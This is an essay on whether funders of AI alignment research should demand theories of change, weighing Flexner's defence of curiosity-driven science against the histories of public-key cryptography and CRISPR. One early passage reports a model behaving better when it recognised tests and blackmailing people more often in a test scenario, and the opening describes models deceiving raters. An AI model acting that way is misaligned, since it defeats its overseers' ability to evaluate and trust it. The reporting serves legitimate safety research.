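# Unforeseen payoffs of basic research and the demand for impact stories in AI alignment

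## What is asked of alignment researchers, and Flexner's argument against it

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), a request for grant proposals from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), describes two worrying scenarios. In one, companies and governments give important work to AI agents roughly as able as human experts, and some of those agents have developed goals that conflict with their developers' goals. In the other, AI systems have far surpassed human ability, and the methods that controlled earlier systems no longer work. For example, developers often train a model on human ratings of its answers, and a model able to deceive the raters could earn high ratings without behaving as its developers wanted.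 Alignment researchers look for ways to prevent such failures, or at least to catch them early.

The people who fund, train or manage alignment researchers often ask them for an impact story, an explanation in advance of how their work would lead to a stated benefit. The field usually calls this a "theory of change" or "theory of impact". One objection to the practice, much older than AI, is that a good deal of useful science came from people who were following their curiosity and could not have said what their work would be good for. In 1939 the American educator Abraham Flexner used such cases to defend unrestricted research.

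### A short impact story

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives a short example of an impact story. The company's interpretability team, which studies how the inner workings of neural networks produce their behaviour, wanted to address evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. Developers need to know how well aligned future models are. They cannot learn this from tests if models behave better in tests than in real use, so the nearer goal is to stop models from doing that. Because nobody can experiment on future models yet, the team proposes a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real goal. The task is to take a current model that changes its behaviour when it notices a test and see whether some intervention suppresses the change.

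The team had in mind Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern associated with that recognition from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%.

Such a story is attractive because researchers can see which step fails. The third step fails if the intervention changes the model's behaviour through some side effect rather than by suppressing its awareness of the test, and the team calls checking this a core difficulty. But the Anthropic work did not start from the story. By Google DeepMind's own account, it began when researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed people more often in a test scenario. The three steps may still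 be a good guide for the next project on the subject.

### Who asks for one, and why

MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, makes the demand most explicitly. Its *Research Plan* (2024) required scholars to name a plausible way in which advanced AI could cause serious harm, then explain how their project might reduce that risk and how it might fail to. Of 100 marks, 40 went to this theory of change, 20 to the description of the danger and 40 to the planned activities. Graders asked whether the proposed mechanism seemed reasonable and whether the scholar had stated the assumptions behind it. MATS wanted scholars to examine their own projects critically and to learn to explain the importance of their research persuasively to funders. Those aims can conflict, since a persuasive account may earn the same marks as a true one. However, the mentor's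 judgement, rather than the score, remained the main test for staying on, and scholars could depart somewhat from their plans.

Among funders, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked for something looser. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme with several public and private partners, and judged first-stage proposals on five criteria. One was whether a proposal was "actionable". Under that heading, *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* told applicants to "outline pathways for impact", which could include how they would share their findings and with whom. The programme received more than 800 applications. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that staff worked with the 101 shortlisted applicants to "sharpen their theory of change", and that 60 projects won grants. The requirement did not keep theorists out, as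 one grant went to a group led by economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules, incentives and information shape behaviour. However, the list of winners does not show how many people the requirement discouraged from applying.

Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million in five months, and warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to the two scenarios described above. It had already made much of that connection for them in *TAIS RFP*, a guide to 21 research areas, where it explains why it wants certain kinds of work and what a project must do to qualify. It set a high bar for three areas: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. In a footnote to its call, the funder concedes that fundamental research often takes years or even decades to yield usable techniques.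 It was willing to pay for some anyway, in the hope that AI would take many years to become dangerously capable, that society would slow it down, or that AI assistants would speed up the research.

Research leads also ask for impact stories because they distrust their own enthusiasm. Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes that researchers fool themselves easily and can lose months to problems that are interesting but unimportant. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and particularly values work that pays off within two to five, because it thinks AI with general human-level ability could arrive that soon. A focused project therefore starts from a theory of change. An exploratory project may start from curiosity, but after a fixed period (the team aims for two weeks) the researcher should find an objective test of what has turned up or move on. Google DeepMind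 adds in a companion post that even exploratory work needs "at least one somewhat plausible story for how it helps".

The practice is now widespread. Arb Research, a consultancy, surveyed technical AI safety in 2025 and gave a theory of change, sometimes only a sentence long, for most of the agendas it covered. The demand therefore ranges from one plausible sentence to an account that counts for 40% of a grade, and an argument that defeats the stricter demand may not defeat the weaker one.

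### Flexner's essay

Flexner was the founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which gave scholars a salary and left them alone. When a Harvard professor with a stipend wrote to ask what his duties were, Flexner answered, "You have no duties—only opportunities."

Flexner (1939), in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, recalls a conversation with George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who meant to devote his fortune to education in useful subjects. Flexner asked him who he thought was the most useful scientist in the world, and Eastman named Guglielmo Marconi. Flexner replied that Marconi's contribution to radio was "practically negligible". James Clerk Maxwell had done the essential calculations on electricity and magnetism in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz had detected radio waves in 1887 and 1888. Neither man, Flexner said, had thought about practical use. Marconi had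 added "merely the last technical detail", mainly a receiver that engineers had since almost entirely abandoned.

Flexner told Eastman that "Marconi was inevitable," meaning that somebody else would have built the radio without him. Much of Flexner's argument depends on this claim, but he does not ask the same question about Maxwell or Hertz. If another physicist would have detected the waves a few years later, then Hertz was inevitable too, and the comparison is weaker evidence about who was useful than Flexner thought. Later in the essay, Flexner himself warns against crediting any discovery wholly to one person, and compares science to the Mississippi, which countless streams feed.

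Flexner's other examples vary in quality. The best is Paul Ehrlich, who as a seventeen-year-old student at Strasbourg neglected his dissection and covered his desk with spots of coloured dye. When his professor asked what he was doing, Ehrlich replied "Ich probiere" (roughly, "I'm trying things out"), and the professor let him carry on. A fellow student, Weigert, later applied Ehrlich's experiments to staining bacteria, which helped to distinguish different kinds, and Ehrlich himself developed the stains that hospitals used every day on blood samples. Michael Faraday's work on electricity also fits Flexner's argument, at least if Flexner is right that Faraday never cared about utility. So does group theory, a branch of abstract algebra that physicists later needed to interpret the light that atoms emit and absorb.

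Some of Flexner's other examples fit his argument badly. The mathematicians who discovered the calculus of probability wanted to rationalise gambling. They failed but supplied the basis of insurance, so they had a wrong impact story rather than none. Rayon makers learned to spin their fibre without water when the supply in a French factory stopped by accident, which was a lucky discovery in industrial production rather than basic research. Albert Einstein's 1924–25 work on an idealised gas helped explain, some fifteen years later, why liquid helium flows so easily near absolute zero, but this advance in physics had no practical benefit yet in sight.

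Basic research can also lead to unforeseen harms. Flexner mentions that the chemistry that gave industry its dyes also led to nitroglycerine, and that airplanes became weapons. He answers that scientists are no more to blame for this than for an earthquake. That may settle whether scientists are to blame, but a funder who wants to know whether undirected research does more good than harm would still have to count the weapons.

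Flexner admits that giving researchers freedom will waste some "precious dollars" and "free some harmless cranks." He argues that the waste only looks prodigious, because all the waste in the development of bacteriology is as nothing beside what Louis Pasteur, Robert Koch, Ehrlich and others gave to medicine. This has some force as an argument about a portfolio, since a few very large successes can outweigh many failures. But bacteriology is a field that succeeded, and Flexner does not try to count the fields that absorbed money and clever people and returned nothing of use.

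Flexner also doesn't think research has to be justified by its use. He pleads for "the abolition of the word 'use'", says that a poem or a mathematical truth needs no further defence, and declines to defend his own institute by its likely benefits. This argument is little help to an alignment researcher applying for a grant, because alignment funders pay for research in the hope that it will make AI safer, and a project that only satisfied curiosity would not do that. His other claim, that people who ignore use end up producing more useful results, does carry over to alignment.

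Flexner qualifies even that claim. Pasteur worked on practical problems in grape-growing and brewing and developed far-reaching theory from them, a combination of motives that later writers called "Pasteur's quadrant". Ehrlich, who had experimented with dyes when he was young, "turned fiercely upon the problem of syphilis" and pursued it until he had a drug, salvarsan. Frederick Banting's discovery of insulin also came from work on a practical problem, diabetes. Flexner explains that a great deal of "useless" knowledge had accumulated by then, and the time was ripe for practical questions. This explanation is sensible, but it makes his principle depend on a judgement about timing. Alignment researchers disagree about whether their field is ripe in this sense.

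Robbert Dijkgraaf, a later director of the Institute for Advanced Study, restated Flexner's case in 2017 in the institute's *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*. He adds that research can be useful in ways that have little to do with its findings. For example, the World Wide Web began in 1989 as a tool for particle physicists at CERN to share information. An impact story for a particle accelerator would probably not have included the web, even with a perfect forecast of the physics.

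### The argument in steps

Applied to alignment, the argument runs:

1. Much of the most useful science rests on research that people did without aiming at its eventual use.
2. Those researchers could not, at the time, have given an honest and accurate account of how their work would become useful.
3. A funder or manager who insisted on such an account would therefore have stopped or discouraged a good part of that research.
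4. The benefits lost in this way would have exceeded the money and effort saved on research that leads nowhere.
5. Alignment research resembles those earlier fields closely enough for the same to hold.

Conclusion: funders and managers should not require impact stories from alignment researchers.

Flexner asserts the first and fourth premises and takes the second for granted. He makes the third stronger than the argument needs, claiming that bacteriologists could never have produced the benefits they did "if the idea of possible use had permeated their minds". But his list of bacteriologists includes Pasteur, who did think about a practical use, brewing beer. The fifth premise comes from people who apply the argument to AI. For example, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo wrote in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the most important breakthroughs almost never have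 a theory of change that anyone could identify in advance.

Histories of single discoveries can test the first two premises fairly well. They are weaker evidence on the third, because a researcher who has to fill in a form may write something plausible but wrong, get the money, and do the same work anyway. They can barely test the fourth, because historians rarely write about cranks.

Flexner concludes that nobody should demand impact stories at all. For this to follow in alignment, the demand must do more harm than good across the whole field, including the projects where it stops somebody from wasting a year. A weaker conclusion would require the premises to prove less.

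A more modest conclusion is that some share of the work should be exempt from the demand for impact stories. An advocate of exemption only has to show that the demand would exclude some very valuable research and that no one can identify that research in advance. This argument doesn't settle how large the share should be, which is most of the practical disagreement. Google DeepMind's two weeks of free exploration are already a small exemption, and a critic of the team would presumably want a longer one.

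Another position is that researchers can still be asked for impact stories, but that nobody should rank projects by them, because they predict the value of research too poorly. MATS could still ask its scholars for a theory of change, because writing one may expose a flaw in the plan, but it would have little reason to give the theory 40 marks. The claim that impact stories predict poorly is statistical, so a handful of famous discoveries cannot establish it. Testing it would require judging a large set of projects in advance and following up on all of them, including the failures.

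### Five questions for any historical case

Whether a particular discovery supports the argument depends on five things, and Flexner's radio example shows why each matters.

1. What did the researchers want? If they were already after the eventual use, the case counts against the first premise. Flexner says that Maxwell and Hertz had no practical objective.
2. Was an honest impact story available at the time? Flexner runs this together with motive, but a person can work from curiosity and still be able to see an application. Maxwell in 1865 had little to go on. By 1888 the electric telegraph was decades old, and a physicist who could detect electrical waves across a room might have guessed at signalling without wires, whether or not he cared about it.
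3. How long was the lag between the finding and its first important use? Marconi applied for his first radio patent in 1896, thirty-one years after Maxwell's calculations and eight after Hertz completed his experiments. For a field that may have only a few years, the difference between those two numbers is large.
4. What was the counterfactual? If others were close behind, the researcher's freedom from practical demands brought the benefit forward by a few years at most. Flexner asks this about the inventor and leaves it out for the scientists.
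5. Who spotted the use? In this case it was Marconi, a man with, in Flexner's words, "no thought but use". He could do nothing without Maxwell and Hertz, but the waves had been public knowledge for years before he turned them into a means of communication, and a field made up only of people like Hertz would still have been waiting for someone to do it.

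## Number theory and public-key cryptography

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike use for number theory, and that it seemed "very unlikely that anyone will do so for many years." Number theory is the study of whole numbers, especially primes, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Hardy hoped that his subject's remoteness from ordinary life would keep it "gentle and clean". Encryption based on number theory now protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets, so people who defend curiosity-driven research like to quote him.

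Hardy's prediction was more cautious than its reputation suggests. The first cipher known to rely on the difficulty of factoring numbers into primes dates from 1973, 33 years after he wrote, which can fairly be called "many years". He also accepted that some highbrow mathematics might become useful in unexpected ways, but he thought the evidence so far showed that the dull and elementary parts were the ones with practical use.

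### From Fermat to the 1970s

Pierre de Fermat, a French lawyer who did mathematics in his spare time, stated the key theorem in 1640. He was interested in perfect numbers, such as 6 and 28, which equal the sum of their smaller divisors. His theorem is that if p is a prime and M is not a multiple of p, then M raised to the power p − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For example, 2⁴ is 16, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

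The proof starts by doubling each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and keeping only the remainders on division by 5. This gives 2, 4, 1 and 3, the same numbers in a different order, so their product is still 24. Doubling four numbers also multiplies their product by 2⁴, so 2⁴ × 24 and 24 leave the same remainder on division by 5. Cancelling the 24 shows that 2⁴ leaves a remainder of 1. The same argument works for any prime.

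Leonhard Euler published a proof in the following century, and in 1763 he extended the theorem to divisors that are not prime. When the divisor n is the product of two different primes p and q, the exponent becomes (p − 1)(q − 1), and the theorem holds for any M that shares no factor with n. Carl Friedrich Gauss introduced the modern notation for the arithmetic of remainders in 1801.

In 1874 the economist William Stanley Jevons pointed out that multiplying two numbers is much easier than recovering them from their product. He gave his readers the number 8,616,460,799 and doubted that anyone but himself would ever know which two numbers he had multiplied to get it (89,681 and 96,079). Jevons was illustrating a point about logic, but RSA later used the same asymmetry to solve a problem that nobody had in 1874.

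### The key-distribution problem

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, usually by courier or registered mail. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) explained why this would soon become impractical. Cheap digital hardware was bringing cryptography to cash dispensers and computer terminals, and a business could not wait for a courier whenever it met a new customer. Each pair of users who might want to talk privately also needed their own key, so a network of n users could need (n² − n)/2 keys, or almost 500 billion for a million users.

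Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed two remedies. One was a public-key cryptosystem, in which each user publishes an encryption key and keeps a different decryption key secret. Anyone can then send the user a private message, as long as nobody can feasibly work out the decryption key from the encryption key. They described what such a system had to do but admitted that the problem of building one was "still largely open".

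"New Directions in Cryptography" proposed a way for two strangers to agree on a shared key in public. Suppose everyone knows the prime 11 and the number 2. Alice secretly picks 3 and sends Bob 2³ = 8. Bob secretly picks 4 and sends Alice the remainder when 2⁴ is divided by 11, which is 5. Alice computes 5³ = 125, and Bob computes 8⁴ = 4,096. Both numbers leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, so Alice and Bob now share the number 4, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper would have to recover one of the secret exponents, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer when the prime is hundreds of digits long.

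Diffie and Hellman had in effect written an impact story with one step missing. They named the benefit, the obstacle and the properties a solution needed. One reviewer who mentioned their proposed techniques remained "unconvinced".

### RSA with small numbers

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT supplied the missing step within five months, and named their system RSA after themselves. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, which they submitted in April 1977 and published in 1978, write that Diffie and Hellman's article "motivated our research". A user sets up the system as follows:

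1. Choose two primes, here p = 3 and q = 11, and multiply them to get n = 33.
2. Calculate (p − 1)(q − 1) = 2 × 10 = 20.
3. Choose e = 3 and d = 7, whose product, 21, is one more than a multiple of 20.
4. Publish n and e. Keep d, p and q secret.

To send the message 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides it by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver calculates 31⁷ = 27,512,614,111 and divides it by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4.

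Euler's theorem makes this work. Encrypting and then decrypting raises the message to the power 3 × 7 = 21. By the theorem, 4²⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 33, so 4²¹ leaves a remainder of 4. For messages that are multiples of 3 or 11, which Euler's theorem does not cover, the same result follows from applying Fermat's version to each prime separately.

Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out d, so real keys have to be much larger. Rivest and colleagues recommended primes of 100 digits each. To find one, a computer checks random odd numbers, about 115 on average, using a test that Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen had just published. The figure of 115 comes from the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are among large numbers. The system would work just as well without a proof of this theorem, the deepest in the paper.

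### The earlier discovery at GCHQ

Diffie and Hellman did not know that the British intelligence agency GCHQ had conceived of public-key cryptography before them. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reports the release of two papers Ellis wrote in 1970 on what he called non-secret encryption, one for digital signals and one for analogue. Since he considered analogue signals too, he probably had no particular number theory in mind. Bruce Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* describes Ellis's result as an existence proof. Ellis showed that a sender needs no secret key, but his scheme required impractically large tables.

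Clifford Cocks's *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973) supplied the mathematics in about a page. The receiver multiplies two primes and sends out the product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N and sends back the remainder after dividing by N, so Cocks's system is RSA with e equal to N. With the primes 3 and 11, the sender would calculate the 33rd power of 4 instead of the third, and would still send 31.

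Malcolm Williamson, a colleague, proposed another scheme in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*. He acknowledged that it was secure only as long as nobody found a good algorithm for the eavesdropper's problem, and added that any encryption method must depend on something similar. Schneier credits him with a 1974 algorithm much like Diffie and Hellman's.

GCHQ had a precise goal, the right mathematics and a strong interest in secrecy, but it appears to have made little use of these discoveries. According to the Wikipedia article *RSA (algorithm)*, most of those who knew of Cocks's system considered it a curiosity because it needed expensive computers, and there is no public evidence that anyone deployed it. GCHQ disclosed the work only in 1997, according to the US government profile *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

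### Elliptic curves and lattices

In 1985 Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed replacing the powers in Diffie and Hellman's exchange with points on an elliptic curve, the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. To add two points on such a curve, one draws the line through them, finds the third place where it meets the curve, and reflects that point in the horizontal axis. Cryptographers use remainders on division by a large prime as coordinates, so there is no curve to draw, but the formulas for addition still work.

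Alice secretly picks a number, adds a public point to itself that many times, and sends Bob the result. Bob does the same with his own number, and each then adds the point they received to itself as many times as their own secret number. Recovering a secret number from these points seems to be much harder than recovering one from ordinary powers, so a 256-bit key gives about as much protection as a 3,072-bit RSA key.

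Elliptic-curve cryptography draws on deeper mathematics than RSA does. In the 1930s Helmut Hasse proved that the number of points on an elliptic curve modulo a prime is always close to that prime. A designer has to know the exact number, because a curve is easy to attack if that number has only small prime factors. In 1985 René Schoof published a fast way to count the points, which relies on Hasse's result.

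In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break RSA by factoring numbers quickly, and his method also recovers the secrets in Diffie and Hellman's exchange and its elliptic-curve version. No such computer exists yet, but an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later if one is built. The US standards agency NIST therefore ran an open competition for replacements and issued the first standards in August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

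The underlying problem is called "learning with errors". A user picks a secret list of numbers and publishes many equations about them, each slightly wrong. If the equations were exact, anyone could solve them by the elimination method taught in school, but elimination magnifies the errors until the answer is useless. Finding the secret amounts to finding the lattice point nearest to a given point. Hermann Minkowski had used lattices in the 1890s to study questions about whole numbers. Oded Regev already had cryptography in mind when he introduced learning with errors in 2005, so the later part of this history is much more goal-directed than the beginning. The standards have spread quickly. According to Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, ML-KEM now protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare.

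### How much the failed attacks are worth

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Rivest and colleagues argued instead that famous mathematicians had worked on it for three hundred years, and that their failure to find a fast method had "partially" certified RSA. If so, number theorists gave cryptography not only theorems but also a long record of failed attempts, which nobody could have produced quickly.

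The record was less extensive than it sounds, because few people before 1977 had either a computer or a strong reason to factor large numbers. Once RSA gave them a reason, methods improved rapidly. Rivest and colleagues had recommended a 200-digit n for safety against future developments, and estimated that the fastest method they knew would take 3.8 billion years to factor it. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number, and in September 2026 the engineer Eric Lu factored a 260-digit one (Hall 2026, *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*). Later that month Stephen Weis published the factors of a 270-digit number, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude (Weis 2026, *RSA-896*). The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, using existing factoring software that Claude had adapted (Eisele 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*).

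The keys now in common use have 617 digits (2,048 bits) and remain secure. AI agents at Google DeepMind made older 1,024-bit keys cheaper to attack, but Kovacs reports no threat to the longer ones (*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, 2026). Other advances were theoretical. *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a far better guarantee on the running time of factoring methods that make no random choices. Google's Cogentic system improved on the best proven speed for factoring, which dated from 1992, though *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) calls this a theoretical milestone rather than a practical threat.

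The lattice standards came closer to being vulnerable. To keep keys short, ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which comes from number systems that Ernst Kummer studied in the 1840s. In November 2026 Anthropic showed cryptographers a quantum attack, found by an internal Claude model, that exploits this kind of structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, explains that the attack improves relative to older ones as each structured block of the lattice grows. The standards increase security by adding more blocks of a fixed size. Even against the smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which is completely infeasible.

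CIRG expects the attack to improve and advises people to keep adopting the new standards while NIST adds others based on different mathematics. Mathematicians had known about these number systems for about 180 years, evidently without discovering this weakness.

Directed effort can also provide evidence that a cipher is secure. Rivest and colleagues mention that IBM spent seventeen person-years trying to break the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, and that IBM's failure to break it served as certification. A government that badly needed RSA could have hired people to attack it. They would have worked for years rather than the centuries mathematicians had spent on factoring, but with computers and a clear target.

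### Could the mathematics have been worked out on demand?

Cryptographers probably could have worked out the theorems behind RSA when they needed them. Rivest and colleagues took them from a 1972 textbook. Without it, a cryptographer would have had to notice that the remainders of successive powers repeat in a regular cycle, a pattern that appears within a few pages of arithmetic, and then find the short proof. This fits Hardy's view that the mathematics with practical uses is elementary, although he counted Fermat and Euler among the mathematicians whose work was almost wholly useless.

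A proof that is easy to follow may be hard to find, and nobody published a proof of Fermat's little theorem until almost a century after he stated it. A cryptographer who knew no number theory might never have thought to look at remainders. Ellis knew what he wanted in 1970 but did not find it himself. He probably needed a colleague who knew the right textbook. That is a reason to keep some number theorists around, but a weaker reason to leave them entirely free of practical questions.

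Elliptic curves make a stronger case. A team with a deadline would have been very unlikely to develop the theory up to Hasse's bound just to get shorter keys. Koblitz and Miller could propose elliptic-curve cryptography because other people had spent decades studying these curves for their own sake. But the benefit was smaller, because public-key cryptography already worked. Without elliptic curves, people would have used longer keys and slower calculations.

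### The five questions

1. What did the researchers want? Fermat, Euler and Hasse were trying to understand numbers, which supports Flexner's first premise. Ellis, Cocks, Diffie, Hellman and the RSA group wanted secure communication. The US Navy's research office helped to pay for RSA, so number theory's warlike sponsors arrived along with its use.
2. Was an honest impact story available? Fermat and Euler had none, and Hardy in 1940 would have had to foresee networks of computers on which strangers do business. After Diffie and Hellman's paper in November 1976, a specialist in primes or factoring could have written a good one. A funder who insisted on a story would have turned the same research down in 1970 and been right to accept it in 1977.
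3. How long was the lag? RSA came 337 years after Fermat's theorem, and elliptic-curve cryptography about fifty years after Hasse's. Most of the first wait was for computers. Once somebody had stated the problem, the solution took less than four years at GCHQ and five months in public.
4. What was the counterfactual? Two groups found RSA independently, so no single inventor was essential. Without factoring, cryptographers would still have had the system that Robert McEliece built in 1978 from error-correcting codes, which engineers use to protect signals from noise. Its keys are much larger, and the codes themselves use finite fields, another product of pure algebra. Number theory therefore made public-key cryptography much more convenient, and may not have been necessary for it to exist.
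5. Who spotted the use? Mostly people who started from the practical problem and then searched for mathematics that fitted it. Koblitz is a partial exception, a number theorist who saw a use for curves he already knew, but he did so nine years after Diffie and Hellman had told everyone what to look for.

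## Bacterial immunity and CRISPR genome editing

CRISPR is now the best-known method of genome editing, which means changing DNA at a chosen place in a living cell. It came from research on an odd pattern in bacterial DNA that turned out to belong to an immune system protecting bacteria from viruses. The people who first studied the pattern were not thinking about human genes. The first edits in human cells came 26 years after the pattern was found, compared with the more than three centuries it took for number theory to be used in cryptography.

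Eric Lander's *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016) is the fullest account of those years. When he wrote it, Lander directed the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard, which was in a legal dispute over CRISPR patents. His critics mostly attack his description of the last steps, in 2012 and 2013.

### Repeats nobody could explain

In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and his colleagues in Japan were sequencing a gene of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that affects one of its enzymes. Next to the gene they found the same short sequence five times, separated by 32-letter stretches that all differed. Each repeat was partly palindromic, so the DNA folded back on itself and disrupted the sequencing reaction, and reading the region took several months. *History of CRISPR-Cas from Encounter with a Mysterious Repeated Sequence* (Ishino, Krupovic and Forterre, 2018) reports that the 1987 paper mentioned the repeats in its discussion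 without explaining them. Biologists then had too few other sequences to compare them with.

Francisco Mojica, a doctoral student at the University of Alicante, found similar repeats in a microbe from the local salt marshes while studying how it responds to salt. He came across the Japanese paper and reasoned that a structure shared by such distant relatives must do something important. His early guesses, that the repeats regulated genes or helped divide up copied DNA, were wrong. According to Scientific American's *5 Big Mysteries about CRISPR's Origins*, his laboratory went years without funding, and eminent scientists told him not to care so much about repeats. His university had little money or space for him, so he did most of his work on a computer. By 2000 he had found the repeats in 20 microbes. He later suggested the name CRISPR, for "clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic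 repeats".

In August 2003 Mojica compared the spacers, the varying stretches between the repeats, with public DNA databases. He had tried this before and found nothing, but the databases had grown. Of some 4,500 spacers, 88 resembled a known sequence, and two-thirds of those matched viruses or plasmids (small pieces of DNA that pass between microbes). One spacer in a strain of *E. coli* matched a virus already known to be unable to infect that strain. Mojica concluded that microbes store fragments of past invaders and use them to resist the same invaders later. Four journals rejected his paper before a fifth published it in February 2005.

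Two French groups published similar findings that year. Gilles Vergnaud ran a laboratory for the defence ministry. After intelligence reports that Iraq was developing biological weapons, the ministry had asked him to work on tracing germs to their sources. His group compared 61 samples of plague bacteria from an outbreak in Vietnam. The samples were almost identical except at the CRISPR site, where some had gained new spacers, many of them from a virus. Alexander Bolotin, at France's agricultural research institute, wrongly proposed that the spacers worked by blocking the virus's genetic messages.

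### The test in dairy bacteria

The matching sequences were only circumstantial evidence. The proof came from the food company Danisco, which sold bacterial cultures for making yoghurt and cheese. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, often ruined these cultures. Philippe Horvath's job there included identifying bacterial strains and protecting them from phages. He heard about CRISPR at a conference on lactic-acid bacteria in 2002, began using it to tell strains apart, and by late 2004 had noticed that the spacers in a strain correlated with its resistance to phages.

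In *CRISPR provides acquired resistance against viruses in prokaryotes*, Barrangou, Fremaux and colleagues (2007) exposed a vulnerable bacterial strain to two phages. The survivors had copied pieces of phage DNA, called spacers, into their own CRISPR sites, and those with several new spacers were more resistant. Adding or removing particular spacers changed the resistance, which showed that the spacers caused it. The bacteria also needed a nearby gene, *cas9*, to stay resistant. A few phages could still infect resistant bacteria, and each had a single-letter change in the DNA that matched the spacer.

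Six of the eight authors worked for Danisco. ConfectioneryNews' *Danisco breakthrough could boost cultures' resistance* (2007) reports that the company meant to use the findings to develop resistant cultures. Horvath said that, because of concerns about genetically modified food, the company would simply expose bacteria to phages and "let nature do the work for us". He could therefore have given an honest and fairly accurate impact story for the experiment, about yoghurt rather than genome editing.

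### How Cas9 finds and cuts its target

Over the next four years several groups worked out the mechanism. One part turned up by accident. Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jörg Vogel were cataloguing the RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, in *Streptococcus pyogenes*, the bacterium that causes strep throat. The third most abundant kind came from right beside the CRISPR site, and part of it could pair with the repeats. They reported in 2011 that this "tracrRNA" was essential to the immune system, which works as follows:

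1. The bacterium copies its repeats and spacers into one long strand of RNA.
2. TracrRNA pairs with the repeats, and enzymes cut the strand into short guides, each with the sequence of one spacer.
3. The protein Cas9 binds a guide and its tracrRNA, then drifts along any DNA it meets until it reaches a short tag called a PAM. For the *S. pyogenes* version, the tag is any letter followed by two Gs. The bacterium's own spacers have no such tag beside them, so Cas9 leaves them alone.
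4. Next to the tag, the two strands of DNA come apart. If about 20 letters match, the guide pairs with one of the strands.
5. Two parts of Cas9 each cut one strand, three letters from the tag, which destroys the invader.

To edit a genome, a researcher supplies Cas9 with a guide that matches the target gene. Cas9 cuts the DNA there, and the cell repairs the break. The cell may rejoin the ends imprecisely, losing a few letters and disabling the gene, or it may copy in a new sequence from a template the researcher has added. A 20-letter guide can have any of 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, sequences, and the human genome has about 3 billion letters, so a well-chosen guide can match a single place. However, Cas9 tolerates some mismatches and sometimes cuts elsewhere.

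John van der Oost's group in the Netherlands had already shown in 2008 that researchers could choose CRISPR's target, by giving *E. coli* artificial spacers against a phage it had never been exposed to. Van der Oost had a large grant for a different project and spent part of it on CRISPR. In his report to the funder five years later, he stressed the value of letting researchers change their plans. One case can't show how often such freedom leads to useful results; that requires studies of many grants.

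Also in 2008, Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer in Chicago asked whether CRISPR attacks DNA itself or the RNA copied from it. They interrupted the target gene with a sequence that removes itself from the RNA copy. The RNA still matched the spacer but the DNA no longer did, and the bacterium lost its protection, which showed that CRISPR attacks DNA. They predicted in their paper that a way to destroy any chosen DNA sequence could have "considerable functional utility", especially outside bacteria. They applied for a patent that covered correcting genes in more complex cells, but had too little experimental evidence and eventually abandoned the application.

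### The people who already wanted to edit genomes

Marraffini and Sontheimer could make this prediction because other biologists had been trying to edit genomes for years. In the late 1980s researchers learned to swap a modified gene into mouse cells, but the swap worked in only about one cell in a million. The early methods for altering animal genomes were so laborious that only a handful of centres could use them, and Montoliu (2016) writes in *On the Origin of CRISPR Cas* that the need for simpler and more efficient tools was obvious. In the mid-1990s biologists found that cutting both strands of DNA at the right place made the swap far more likely. After that they knew they needed a reliable way to cut DNA wherever they chose.

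Zinc-finger nucleases, which came first, are artificial proteins with one part that recognises a DNA sequence and another, taken from a bacterial enzyme, that cuts it. In 2005 the company Sangamo used them in human cells to correct a mutation that causes a severe immune deficiency. But designing one that recognised the right sequence was slow and unreliable. In 2009 two groups deciphered how proteins from a plant-infecting bacterium recognise DNA. Tools built from these proteins, called TALENs, were easier to design, but researchers still had to build a new protein for each target.

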